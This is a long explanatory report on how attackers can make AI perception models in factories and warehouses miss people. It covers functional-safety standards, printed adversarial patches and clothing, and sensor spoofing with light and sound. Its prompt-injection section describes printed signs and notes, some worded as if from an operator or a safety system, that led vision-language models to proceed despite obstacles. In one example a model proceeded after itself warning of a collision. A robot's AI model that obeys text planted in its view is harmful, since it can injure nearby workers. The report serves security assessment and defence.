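# Adversarial manipulation of safety-relevant perception models in industry, and the place of security in AI safety assessment

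## What does a perception model do in machine safety, and how is it normally assessed?

A perception model is a trained model that turns data from cameras, lidar, radar or other sensors into outputs such as "a person is here". Factories and warehouses are starting to use these models around robots, vehicles and presses, where a false output can mean that a machine keeps moving towards someone. Adversarial manipulation is a deliberate attempt to make a model produce a false output. Engineers have decades of practice in showing that protective equipment works despite worn parts and design mistakes, but they have far less practice with learned models, and even less with people who deliberately manipulate them.

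A hypothetical automated forklift carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. It has a forward-facing camera and must stop when somebody is in its path. Light from the aisle passes through the lens onto an image sensor, which produces a grid of numbers, say, ten times a second. Software corrects the exposure and lens distortion, then shrinks the picture to the size the detector requires. The detector is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose parameters, often millions of them, come from training on labelled pictures. It outputs a list of rectangles, each with a label ("person", "pallet truck") and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

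A threshold turns those scores into decisions. If the threshold is 0.5, a rectangle with a score of 0.62 counts as a person and one with a score of 0.41 is discarded. The remaining rectangles go to the safety logic, ordinary software that checks whether a person is in the truck's path and perhaps whether the detection lasts for several frames. If both hold, the logic cuts the drive and applies the brake. If the rectangle that scored 0.41 was a real person, the truck will not stop for them, even if the safety logic and brakes work perfectly, because the logic never receives that detection.

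### Recognising people, and deciding to stop

Older protective devices don't distinguish people from objects. A light curtain triggers when anything crosses it, and a safety laser scanner triggers when anything enters a defined space. This is robust but often annoying, because a passing vehicle halts the robot just as a person does. *PROTECT*, a prototype from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, uses a learned model to distinguish people from vehicles. Cameras watch the surroundings of a robot arm, which runs at full speed when people are far away, slows when one comes nearer and stops when one is close. An automated guided vehicle (a driverless transport cart) can pass without slowing the arm.

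The drawback of a classifier is that it gives no protection to a person it mistakes for something else, whereas a person breaks a light beam regardless of how they look.

Similar models are appearing elsewhere. For forklifts, Motec's *Greater safety for Industrial Trucks* presents a camera with built-in person detection, and Automated Warehouse's *ELOKON launches ELOshieldAI to enhance industrial workplace safety* describes a system that pairs AI vision with radio tags. For mobile robots, KEBA's *Sensor fusion for efficient human-robot collaboration* covers research on tracking people between racks and pallets, where camera-based detection is much less reliable when something hides the person. FORT Robotics (2026) announced a system in which cameras on the building, as well as on the robot, influence how the robot moves.

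Whether a mistake by one of these models can hurt anyone depends on what the model is used for. A safety function is a machine function, such as stopping when a person approaches, whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury. Motec sells its camera as driver assistance, so a driver is still watching if the camera misses a pedestrian. In the hypothetical forklift, nobody is watching, so the detector performs a safety function.

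The same type of vehicle can use machine learning with or without its safety depending on the learned model. In *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence*, Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues (2021), from two German occupational-safety bodies, compare two versions of a driverless transport vehicle that both optimise their route by machine learning. In the acceptable version, conventional protective sensors and conventionally programmed speed control prevent collisions, so a poor route only wastes time. In the other version, a learned model adjusts the speed and keeps learning during operation. They concluded that this vehicle did not meet the EU's Machinery Directive because nobody had a proven method for assessing the risk. Freezing the model stops it from changing during operation, but they add that a frozen model can also be hard to verify. By the same reasoning, safety in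 the forklift example would depend much less on the network if a conventional laser scanner stopped the forklift regardless of the camera, but the basic version of the example has no such scanner.

### Missed people, needless stops and permitted rates

Missing a person is a dangerous failure because it leaves that person unprotected. Stopping for a shadow or a hanging jacket is a safe failure, but Fraunhofer IKS warns that false detections erode trust and hurt performance. If a warehouse's trucks brake every few minutes for nothing, its operators will be tempted to turn the detector's sensitivity down.

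Recall is the share of people actually present that the detector finds:

recall = people detected / (people detected + people missed)

The miss rate is 1 minus recall. Lowering the confidence threshold usually improves recall but also produces more needless stops. No threshold removes both errors, so somebody has to decide how many misses are tolerable.

Functional safety is the discipline of showing that safety functions work reliably enough despite random faults and design errors. It grades this reliability in levels. The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels (PL) a to e, and the more general IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4. A risk assessment determines which level a function needs, and the level rises with the severity of the possible injury and how often people are exposed. Each level sets requirements for design and process, and a permitted rate of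 dangerous failures per hour. For PL d, which robot makers often aim for, and for SIL 2, the rate lies between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, or one dangerous failure in one to ten million hours of operation (about 114 to 1,140 years). SIL 1 and PL b are less strict, with a ceiling of 10⁻⁵ per hour.

A miss rate counts failures per person shown to the camera rather than per unit of time, so converting between the two kinds of rate takes assumptions. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, a white paper by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026), also from Fraunhofer IKS, provides the most instructive worked example. Their laboratory setup has a robot arm surrounded by three ceiling cameras that record colour and depth. The arm must stop for people but may keep working beside guided vehicles. From a risk assessment, they derived a requirement for a "sufficiently low" rate of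 missed people, which they interpreted as PL b.

They then tested the detector on 2,520 frames containing 7,532 labelled people, and it missed 1,897, a miss rate of about 0.25. The test set was deliberately hard, with many people half-hidden or fully covered, so this rate doesn't describe an ordinary factory shift. They addressed the misses by combining frames. If the detector misses a person in a single frame with probability 0.2518, and misses are independent across frames, the probability that it misses them in *n* frames in a row is 0.2518ⁿ. For nine frames this is roughly 4 × 10⁻⁶, below the PL b ceiling of 10⁻⁵.

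There are two problems with relying on that result. First, the 4 × 10⁻⁶ is a probability per encounter, while the ceiling applies per hour. If ten people an hour step in front of the forklift, and each gets nine frames, the expected rate is about 4 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, four times the limit even for PL b. The second and more serious problem is that the result requires misses in different frames to be independent, a condition Kurzidem and colleagues state themselves. A worker who crouches to tie a shoe is still crouching a tenth of a second later. If the network missed the pose once, it will probably miss it again, so nine frames are then little better than one.

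Their own analysis of the errors supports the same conclusion. The misses cluster in recognisable situations, where people are hidden behind a box they are carrying, are bending or lying down, or are wearing unusual clothing such as a fire-protection suit. Their remedy is extra camera angles and conventional motion detection, which doesn't depend on a person's appearance but generally needs the person to move. These measures are sensible against accidents, but an attacker wants a miss that persists from frame to frame, which defeats the nine-frame argument.

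Waiting for nine frames at ten frames per second also takes 0.9 seconds, during which a forklift moving at 2 metres per second travels 1.8 metres. A rule that stops the forklift at the first detection avoids this delay when the detector works, but also stops it for every false alarm.

### Which products have a certificate

In *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), Invanta announced that its camera sensor, which uses a learned detector to stop a machine when a person is in a critical zone, had been certified to SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508. Invanta claims the sensor is the first of its kind in the world.

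Most three-dimensional sensors certified at higher levels work by measuring distance. Robotics and Automation News (2023) reported on a time-of-flight camera from the sensor maker SICK, which times the return of its own light, for applications that need PL c. The robot arm that Rocking Robots describes has range-based object detection and, according to its maker, safety functions certified to PL d. The strongest published figure is for an ultrasonic sensor. Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation* reports that the sensor has SIL 2 and PL d and, according to its manufacturer, Sonair, a probability of dangerous failure below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Sonair adds that no combination of camera and AI currently offers a comparable certified safeguard in full 3D. Sonair has a commercial interest in that claim, but none of the announcements mentioned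 here describes a learned camera detector that reaches PL d.

Several companies want to reach this point. NVIDIA launched a safety platform for robots in June 2026, and Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building the platform into a human-detection system. FORT Robotics calls its building-camera system "safety-certifiable", meaning that it could be certified in the future. According to *Sick und Nvidia entwickeln Dynamic Safety*, an article in the German trade magazine B&I, SICK is still evaluating what AI-based perception could do for machine safety. The forklift in the example, whose only protection is a camera and a network, is therefore somewhat ahead of what is on the market.

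### Why a trained network fits badly into functional safety

Functional safety has traditionally dealt with two kinds of failure, random and systematic. Hardware wears out at random, and engineers can estimate how often. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause and only a change in design or process can remove them. Engineers address them by writing a specification and checking the code against it line by line.

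A person detector has no such specification. Machine learning is used because nobody can write down, in a form a programmer could implement, what every person looks like from every angle and in all kinds of clothing. Kurzidem and colleagues treat the training data as the specification and try to keep it representative by describing the operating conditions in detail, including lighting, dust, background, and how fast people move (they assume a walking speed of up to 1.6 metres per second). If the detector misses people in fire-protection suits, the cause may be missing training images rather than an error in the code.

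ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, describes this problem. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the identical text in India as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report adds that engineers can't test a network against each hazard separately, as they can with ordinary safety software. For example, new training pictures of crouching workers can change how the model handles workers who carry boxes, so a repair for one hazard may reopen another. Test coverage suffers as well, because the structure of a network doesn't correspond to the structure of the problem, which makes many established techniques for choosing test cases less effective.

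TR 5469 classifies applications along two axes. The usage level describes what the AI does. It runs from A1, where AI inside a safety-related system can make automated decisions, through uses in diagnosis and development, to D, where engineers have isolated the AI so that it cannot affect safety. The technology class describes whether known methods are sufficient to establish safety. Existing functional-safety standards suffice for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which developers can identify. For Class III, no adequate set of methods was known at publication. The forklift's detector is at level A1, and TR 5469 describes deep-learning models as likely to fall into Class II or III. The assessment therefore depends largely on whether the detector's developers can justify placing it in Class II. TR 5469 provides a framework for that argument but no threshold for passing.

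Experts in AI and in functional safety are jointly writing a successor to TR 5469, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project entry shows that Part 1 will contain requirements, whereas TR 5469 is only informative. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, the examples of application in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026. Kurzidem and colleagues wrote that same month that developers could not yet use the series. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a post to a specialist mailing list, Michael Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, thought that anyone defending the use of AI in safety at that moment would be asked why they had taken the risk. He could also imagine a day when people would have to explain why they had not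 used it.

### Safety, security and where an attacker can act

TR 5469 takes its definition of safety from IEC 61508, which defines it as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Security here means protection against deliberate interference, as opposed to faults and accidents. A security breach is also a safety problem when it can injure someone. For example, if a person disables the forklift's detector, the forklift could hit a pedestrian in the aisle.

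TR 5469 separates attack inputs that break the software, such as data that overflow a memory buffer, from those that leave the software running normally but make the model compute a wrong answer. For the first kind, it refers to established IT-security standards. For the second, it states that following existing standards for non-AI systems is not sufficient and that developers should evaluate how such attacks would affect functional safety. Controlling the malicious act itself is outside its scope. According to BSI, the British standards body, the planned series will include "general considerations on how security threats can affect safety".

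An attacker can act at three places in the forklift's chain: the scene, the sensor, and the model with its software. In the scene, the attacker changes what is in front of the camera, for instance with a printed pattern, and every component then works as designed on a misleading image. At the sensor, stray light or false signals make the measurements differ from what is in the aisle. The model and its software include the training data, the stored parameters, the confidence threshold and the connection that carries the stop command to the brake.

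## How can something placed in view make a model miss a person?

The scene is the easiest to reach of the three places where an attacker can interfere with the forklift. The attacker needs no access to the truck or its software, only an object that the camera will see, such as a poster, a jacket or a printed sheet. Researchers discovered the weakness behind such attacks when they altered the pixel values of stored images, and it is easiest to explain in that setting.

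### How small changes add up

An adversarial example is an input deliberately shaped to make a model give a wrong output. Finding one takes much the same calculation as training the model. Training relies on a loss function, L(θ, x, y), which measures how wrong the model's output is. Here x is the image as a list of numbers, y is the correct label and θ is the model's parameters. The loss is close to zero when the model confidently gives the right label, and large when it confidently gives a wrong one. The gradient of the loss with respect to θ shows how the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly, and training uses it to adjust the parameters to reduce the loss.

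An attacker leaves θ alone and takes the gradient with respect to x instead. This gives one number for every pixel value, and its sign shows whether raising or lowering that value makes the output worse. If δ is the change that the attacker adds to the image, the problem is:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here δᵢ is the change to the i-th pixel value and ε is the largest change the attacker allows. If ε is small enough, a human sees no difference between the altered image and the original.

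A classifier with four pixels is small enough to attack by hand. It computes a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + b

and turns it into a confidence p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) that a person is present. Suppose training has produced the weights w = (2, −1, 1, −2) and the constant b = −0.3. An image of a person has the pixel values x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3), on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Then s = 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.4 and p is about 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier reports a person.

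When the image shows a person, the usual loss is −ln p, which here is 0.51. Its gradient with respect to pixel i is −(1 − p)wᵢ, roughly (−0.8, 0.4, −0.4, 0.8) for the four pixels. With ε = 0.1, the attacker changes each pixel by 0.1 in the direction of the gradient's sign, giving (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4). The new score is 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.8 − 0.3 = −0.2, so p drops to about 0.45 and the classifier misses the person. The score fell by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, 0.1 × 6 = 0.6.

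A human might notice a change of 0.1, but the attacker can use a much smaller change when the image has more pixels. A colour image of 416 by 416 pixels contains 519,168 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.001 and the attacker changes every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, the score falls by about 2, which is enough to lower a confidence of 0.73 to 0.26. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.003, so a model can work well despite sensor noise and still fail against a deliberate change that is no larger.

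A real detector isn't linear, so its gradient is reliable only close to the image where the attacker calculated it. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard ways of dealing with this. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, as in the example, despite this inaccuracy. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one and keeps the total change within the limit.

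A wrong output matters because of how it makes the machine move. In *ANNIE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for the smallest δ that takes a robot and its surroundings out of a set of safe states. They define these states by separation distance, speed and forbidden contact, based on ISO/TS 15066, a specification for collaborative robots. Their attack succeeded in 50% to 67% of cases, depending on the class of violation, against two research models that turn camera images directly into arm movements. These models aren't person detectors, so the percentages are weak evidence about the forklift, but the definition does apply to it. Under that definition, an attack fails if it lowers the detector's confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 when the threshold is 0.5, or if it causes a single missed frame and the truck stops on the next one.

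### From altered pixels to a printed pattern

An adversarial patch is an adversarial example in the form of a printed or displayed pattern that covers only part of the scene. Somebody standing in an aisle can hold one up without being able to edit pixel values inside the camera. Under this constraint, unlike the one above, the attacker may change the pixels inside the patch as much as they like but can't change the rest of the image. A person can therefore usually see a patch easily, but may not recognise it as an attack.

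The pattern also has to work after a printer has shifted its colours and the camera has photographed it from an unknown distance and angle, in whatever light the warehouse has. If an attacker optimises it for a single photograph, it will probably depend on accidental details of that photograph. Researchers get round this by optimising the average result over many random variations:

minimise E[c(x ⊕ t(p))] over p

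Here p is the patch, x is a randomly chosen picture of a person, and t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of size or brightness. The symbol ⊕ means pasting the transformed patch into the picture, c is the detector's confidence that a person is there, and E is the average over many random choices of x and t. An adjustment to the patch that helps in one view and hurts in ten raises the average confidence, so the optimiser discards it. The result is a pattern that works reasonably well in most views.

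The technique is called expectation over transformation. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, a 2020 paper, credits the technique's originators with the first 3D-printed objects that fooled a classifier despite noise and changes in lighting and camera angle.

### The first patches that hid people

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) believed they were the first to apply such an attack to the detection of people. Earlier physical attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look much the same, whereas people differ in clothing, build and pose.

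They attacked YOLOv2, one of a long series of fast detectors. They ran it on photographs of pedestrians to find the people, pasted a randomly transformed copy of the current patch onto each person, and ran the detector again. The optimiser then used the gradient to change only the patch, leaving the network's parameters fixed. Two other terms in the loss favoured printable colours and smooth transitions between neighbouring pixels.

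Without a patch, recall was 100% because the detector's own output on the clean photographs served as the reference. A patch of random noise reduced it to 87.14% just by covering part of the body. The best optimised patch reduced it to 26.46%, so the detector missed almost three quarters of the people it had previously found. That patch lowered the detector's "objectness" score, its estimate that there is any object at all. A patch that lowered only the score for the class "person" left recall at 77.58%. Lowering the product of the two scores left it at 39.31%, and one patch made this way resembled a teddy bear and was classified as one by the detector.

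Precision is the share of reported detections that are correct. Thys and colleagues report it only as a curve plotted against recall, so there is no single precision figure to cite alongside the 26.46%.

All these percentages come from patches pasted digitally onto photographs. The printed version was a piece of cardboard about 40 centimetres across, which a person held in front of their body. In video footage it seemed to work quite well if the person held it in the right position. This is a physical result, but it is qualitative and comes from an old detector, and a warehouse worker could not do much work while holding a cardboard square in front of their chest.

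### Attacking a model without access to it

In their white-box attack, Thys and colleagues had full knowledge of the model and could calculate its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe the model's outputs or work with a substitute model. A substitute is useful because adversarial examples often transfer, so a pattern optimised on one model also works on another. Models that have learned the same task from similar pictures tend to depend on similar features.

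However, a patch made for one detector does not reliably fool another. The 2019 patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different structure. In the same year, *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, a study of adversarial posters and shirts, found that a pattern made for YOLOv2 also fooled FCOS, a type of detector that was not used in training. A comparison pattern with similar shapes and scales performed poorly, which suggests that the optimised patterns exploit something specific the detectors have learned rather than a general difficulty with busy prints.

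More recent attacks transfer better between detectors. Yan and colleagues tested patches on eight detectors, from YOLOv2 to YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN. They measured average precision, which combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds, as a percentage of its value without a patch. With a patch, it fell below 45% for every combination of the detector used to train the patch and the detector attacked. When both were YOLOv9, it fell to 6.95% on one set of pedestrian photographs. The attack lowers the confidence score, shifts the reported rectangles, and disrupts the step in which a detector merges overlapping rectangles, so that these later stages can't compensate for a low score.

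Keeping the forklift's model secret therefore gives limited protection if its manufacturer started from a publicly available detector, because an attacker can practise on the public version.

### Clothing that works from more than one side

A patch on the chest doesn't work when the camera is behind the person, so researchers have moved on to patterns that cover whole garments. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to print a repeating pattern on cloth and make the clothes from it.

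*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, August 2026) presented camouflage clothing assembled from small patterned tiles. An optimiser chose each tile's pattern and its place on the garment. To make the camouflage work from all sides, the researchers rendered a three-dimensional model of a clothed person from many viewpoints, in simulated sun, rain, dusk and darkness, against backgrounds from a road-driving dataset. The detector YOLOv5 missed the person in 97.5% of test images, compared with 12.8% for random camouflage. When the researchers optimised the pattern for YOLOv8 and tested it on other detectors, YOLOv5 missed the person in 75.8% of test images, the 2026 detector YOLO26 in 63.2% and FCOS in 97.2%.

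Much of the improvement over older patches comes from covering more of the body. The 2019 patch scored only 12.6% in this test, no better than random camouflage, but it reached 62.1% when Wang and colleagues repeated its pattern over all the clothing. The same change raised a newer competing patch from 72.5% to 97.2%, almost as high as their own design.

The effect of distance matters more for a vehicle. These are simulated success rates from the same study:

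| Distance from camera | Camouflage of Wang and colleagues | Random camouflage | Patch of Thys and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 95.9% | 16.8% | 1.4% |
| 4.5 m | 94.4% | 24.0% | 6.3% |
| 6.0 m | 93.0% | 30.1% | 13.9% |
| 7.5 m | 71.8% | 30.1% | 21.7% |
| 9.0 m | 60.8% | 32.2% | 28.1% |

The old patch seems to become more effective with distance, but random camouflage follows a similar trend, so most of the increase is probably due to the detector having more trouble with small figures. At 9 metres, the optimised camouflage adds less than 30 percentage points to the effect of a random pattern. A forklift moving at 2 metres per second takes 1.5 seconds to get from 9 metres to 6, which is about fifteen frames at ten frames per second. To stay undetected throughout, an attacker has to evade detection in all of those frames, at the distances where the attack is weakest.

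Wang and colleagues also had the clothing made and filmed people wearing it indoors and outdoors. The success rate exceeded 90% at most viewing angles over a full turn, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. *VFACamou* (2026), another camouflage study, reports success rates of 66.10% against YOLOv8 and 56.34% against YOLOv9 in its comparison of methods. Its printed textures also still worked outdoors when pose, angle and distance changed.

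Person detectors that use thermal cameras can also be fooled. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes clothing with pieces of aerogel, an insulating material, in positions chosen with a three-dimensional model. When volunteers wore it, the attack success rate against a thermal-image version of YOLOv9 was 80.11% indoors and 76.85% outdoors. The rates were 26.53% and 23.03% for clothing with randomly placed pieces, and 7.12% and 8.38% for ordinary clothing. These controls separate the effect of optimising the positions from the effect of wearing insulation and from the detector's normal misses.

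### What a success rate means for a moving truck

Most of these percentages are shares of frames or single images. *VFACamou*, for example, defines success as the share of a sequence's frames in which the detector misses the person. The forklift's safety logic uses several frames, so the same percentage can describe a weak attack or a dangerous one.

Suppose an attack hides a person in 56% of frames. If the truck stops at the first detection and misses are independent, the chance of nine misses in a row is about 0.5%. If the attack hides the person in 96% of frames, that chance is about 69%. The true chances could be much higher, because the pattern, like the crouching worker's pose, stays in view from one frame to the next. The truck's logic could also require three consecutive detections before it stops, to avoid needless stops. The attacker then needs only one miss in each run of three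 frames. With a 56% miss rate and independent misses, any given run of three frames would trigger a stop only about 9% of the time.

### How much survives outside the laboratory

How much of its effect an adversarial patch loses when printed varies between studies. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* found that digital and physical performance were correlated, but that patches lost some of their effect once printed. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) found a much larger loss, although it doesn't identify its five target objects as people. Patches added digitally reduced the average confidence of YOLOv3 from 0.96 to 0.55 and that of Faster R-CNN from 0.98 to 0.77. Printed patches reduced them only to 0.88 and 0.93.

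Patches did even worse in a drone experiment. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) tested printed patches attached to a Jeep and others laid on the ground along its route. It found no frame in which the patches worked as intended, though it acknowledges a possible implementation error. The ground patches were meant to suppress detection of nearby objects. In a warehouse, that attack would be more worrying than special clothing, because it could endanger somebody who knew nothing about it. Saukh, of Graz University of Technology, tested a patch for use anywhere in the scene and one that partly overlaps its target. Their effect depended notably on size, position, rotation, brightness and hue.

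Physical tests that report success often cover a narrow range of conditions. Yan and colleagues tested their printed patch 20 times at each combination of distance and angle and describe the success rates as high, but the distances were only 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and the angles no more than 30 degrees to either side. A forklift at 2 metres per second crosses 1.5 metres in three quarters of a second, so it would have to start braking before it came that close. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) displays its patches on a screen to make the trials repeatable and fair, but a bright, flat screen is a much easier carrier than creased cloth.

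Results vary widely even between digital tests. In the comparison by Yan and colleagues, the 2019 method reduced the average precision of YOLOv5 to 13.39%, which is close to total failure, but Wang and colleagues found that it had almost no effect on the same detector. Viewing angle can't be the whole explanation, because the method succeeded only 6.1% of the time in Wang and colleagues' tests even from straight ahead. Differences in patch size, the rendering of the person and the detector used for the optimisation probably all contribute. A success rate from one study is therefore a poor predictor of the rate with a different camera in a different building.

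The most recent clothing studies used real people and proper controls, and they show that strong physical attacks on fairly current detectors are possible. We can't tell from them how often such an attack would work against a particular machine.

### Signs that a robot can read

Some newer robots use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, such as a plan of action. An attacker can influence this kind of model with ordinary words, an attack known as prompt injection. The model receives the text on a sign along with the rest of the scene and may treat it as an instruction.

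Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, optimise both the words on a sign and its appearance. They assume the attacker can query the model but knows nothing of its internals. In simulation, their signs succeeded in up to 72.8% of drone landing tests, 81.8% of driving tests and 95.5% of tests where a drone had to identify a target. The wording mattered more than the design. With GPT-4o in the landing task, poorly chosen words in a good design succeeded in 6.30% of tests, good words in a plain design in 25.50%, and good words in a good design in 72.75%.

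They also measured how much optimising over many views helps. Signs tailored to a single image succeeded 84.35% of the time on that image, but only 48.44% on new ones. Signs optimised for a range of images succeeded 72.75% of the time on the images used to design them and about 71% on new ones. As with patches, an attacker gives up some peak strength to get a pattern that keeps working when the view changes.

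In a physical test, Burbano and colleagues placed one small robotic vehicle in front of another, so that the correct output was to stop. They photographed the scene with and without a printed sign and recorded the model's decision. GPT-4o's rate of wrong "proceed" decisions was 4.28% without a sign, 87.76% with a sign on the obstacle and 92.50% with a sign beside it. For InternVL, an openly available model, the rates were 17.40%, 54.29% and 42.14%. In one example, GPT-4o's explanation included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, then gave the sign as a reason to proceed anyway.

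Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler attack in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*. At the Singapore University of Technology and Design, they put printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort toy fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. They combined 20 misleading notes and one harmless control with three table arrangements, three wordings of the operator's command and three models, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials. The models produced plans from photographs, and no arm moved.

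The misleading notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B, while the harmless note never changed the outcome in the attacker's favour. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes worded as if they came from an operator or a safety system succeeded in 56.7% to 80.0% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. Spelling out the sorting rule in the command made these two models more vulnerable overall, apparently because it gave the note a rule to replace.

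The trials provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the ten repetitions used the same image and command, with the models set to vary their answers as little as possible. There were only 567 distinct combinations and 63 distinct images. All three models are also older than the leading ones of late 2026, and the differences between them are a good reason not to assume that newer models behave the same way.

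In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's written explanation mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues call this "conscious" compliance, but the figure shows only that the note's text appears in the explanation. They attribute Qwen's resistance to inattention and claim that it complies whenever its explanation mentions the note. Their own results contradict this claim, because Qwen explicitly rejected the note in its explanations for 20.2% of failed attacks, or about 345 trials, compared with about 90 successful attacks. Inattention may still explain most of the other failures. Simple countermeasures sharply reduced the success rates in this benchmark.

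The systems in these two studies are research set-ups in which a model plans a task or chooses a manoeuvre, and none is a certified safety function. If a warehouse used such a model to choose the forklift's route and a separate detector to stop it, a misleading sign could send the forklift down the wrong aisle without disabling the stop. The sign would become a direct safety problem if the same model also decided whether to brake.

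### Little evidence from industrial scenes

There are very few published attacks on industrial scenes. The person-hiding results above come mainly from photographs of pedestrians, volunteers in ordinary surroundings and computer-generated figures. None includes a success rate for workers in helmets and high-visibility vests, for a forklift's camera or for a robot cell with certified protection. The closest demonstration is a 2022 laboratory test of an industrial robot arm that gripped cards. An adversarial patch made the detector report the wrong position, and the arm gripped the operator's hand instead of the card. The test did not examine whether a patch could make the detector miss a person.

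Industrial prototypes use the same families of detectors that these attacks target. *Real-time Robotics Situation Awareness for Accident Prevention in Industry* (2024) describes a mobile robot that detects helmets and safety vests with YOLOv5 and YOLOv8. *Visual Detection of Personal Protective Equipment and Safety Gear on Industry Workers* (2022) uses YOLOv4 at an entry checkpoint and reports an average precision of 99% at 3 metres and 89% at 5 metres. These figures measure accuracy without an attack. Given the transfer results, such systems are unlikely to be immune to adversarial patterns, but nobody can infer an attack's success rate against them from a street-scene experiment.

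Steady indoor lighting and a fixed camera height could make an attack easier, because the pattern has to work under less varied conditions. A compulsory high-visibility vest could make it harder, because the vest covers much of the torso, where the pattern would otherwise go, and colleagues would notice a worker who wasn't wearing one. A steeper camera angle could also make it harder. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, success fell from 98.8% when the camera looked down at 5 degrees to 88.9% at 30 degrees, the steepest angle they tested. A ceiling camera above a robot cell can look down much more steeply than that.

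## How can an attacker falsify what the sensor measures?

In sensor spoofing, an attacker directs light, sound or radio waves at a sensor so that it reports something that isn't there or misses something that is. This falsifies the sensor's measurements, whereas a printed pattern leaves the camera's measurements intact. The attacker needs no access to the forklift's software and usually no object in its path, but their equipment must be within range of the sensor.

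### Light, sound and interference against cameras

The simplest attack on a camera is to dazzle it. Above a certain brightness, all pixels give the same maximum value, so the outline of a person disappears. *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* reports effective blinding of a camera system for automated vehicles in the laboratory. The detector then finds nobody, which is dangerous if the safety logic treats an empty list of detections as a clear aisle. But software can easily detect a mostly white image and stop the truck, which limits the attacker to causing a needless stop.

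Modulated light is harder to notice. Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of an image one after another. As *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) explains, a flickering light can then add stripes to the picture. In simplified form, the brightness of a pixel in row r is

I(r) = k ∫ (α + β f(t)) dt, from t = tᵣ to t = tᵣ + T

Here k combines the sensor's gain with how much light this part of the scene reflects. α is the ambient light, β is the maximum strength of the attacker's light, and f(t) is its flicker, between 0 and 1. Row r's exposure starts at time tᵣ and lasts for T. Under steady light the integral is the same for every row, but under flickering light some rows come out brighter than others. A global shutter exposes all rows at once, so the flicker can only change the brightness of the whole image.

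*They See Me Rollin'* (Baker, 2021) demonstrated the attack on seven cameras, from cheap internet-connected models to semi-professional surveillance cameras. With well-chosen parameters, the attack hid up to 75% of the objects that the detectors found without it, which would be dangerous if one of them was a person in the forklift's path. Common measures of image distortion did not reveal the attack.

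Sound can blur the image from a camera that uses a motion sensor to detect shaking and shifts its lens to compensate. Sound at the sensor's resonant frequency makes it register movement that isn't happening, so the stabiliser blurs an image that would have been sharp. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) simulates this as a vibration d(t) = A sin(ωt). The vibration is slowest near its turning points, so over complete cycles the image spends two thirds of the exposure in the outer half of its range, which produces a double edge instead of an even smear.

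Stabilisers reach their limit at a shift of about 1% to 3% of the image width. In an image 416 pixels wide, that is 4 to 12 pixels, which could ruin the outline of a distant person 20 pixels wide but would matter much less for someone close to the truck. *TPatch* (2024) combines this attack with an adversarial patch designed to work only when sound blurs the image. Testing the patch without the sound could therefore miss the danger.

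Cameras without a stabiliser can also be vulnerable. *Giving AI a Headache* (2026) reports that low-pitched sound shook an ordinary webcam enough to degrade the output of the detector YOLOv11. It calls the attack "hardware-agnostic", but it tested only one camera model and one fixed sound source, which is far too little to support that claim. The effect might be much smaller on a heavy industrial camera bolted to a truck. *Banshee* (2026) describes an attack on cameras in a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps them steady. Sound moves the camera so far that the tracking software switches to another target. That would be dangerous if a machine had to keep track of one particular person.

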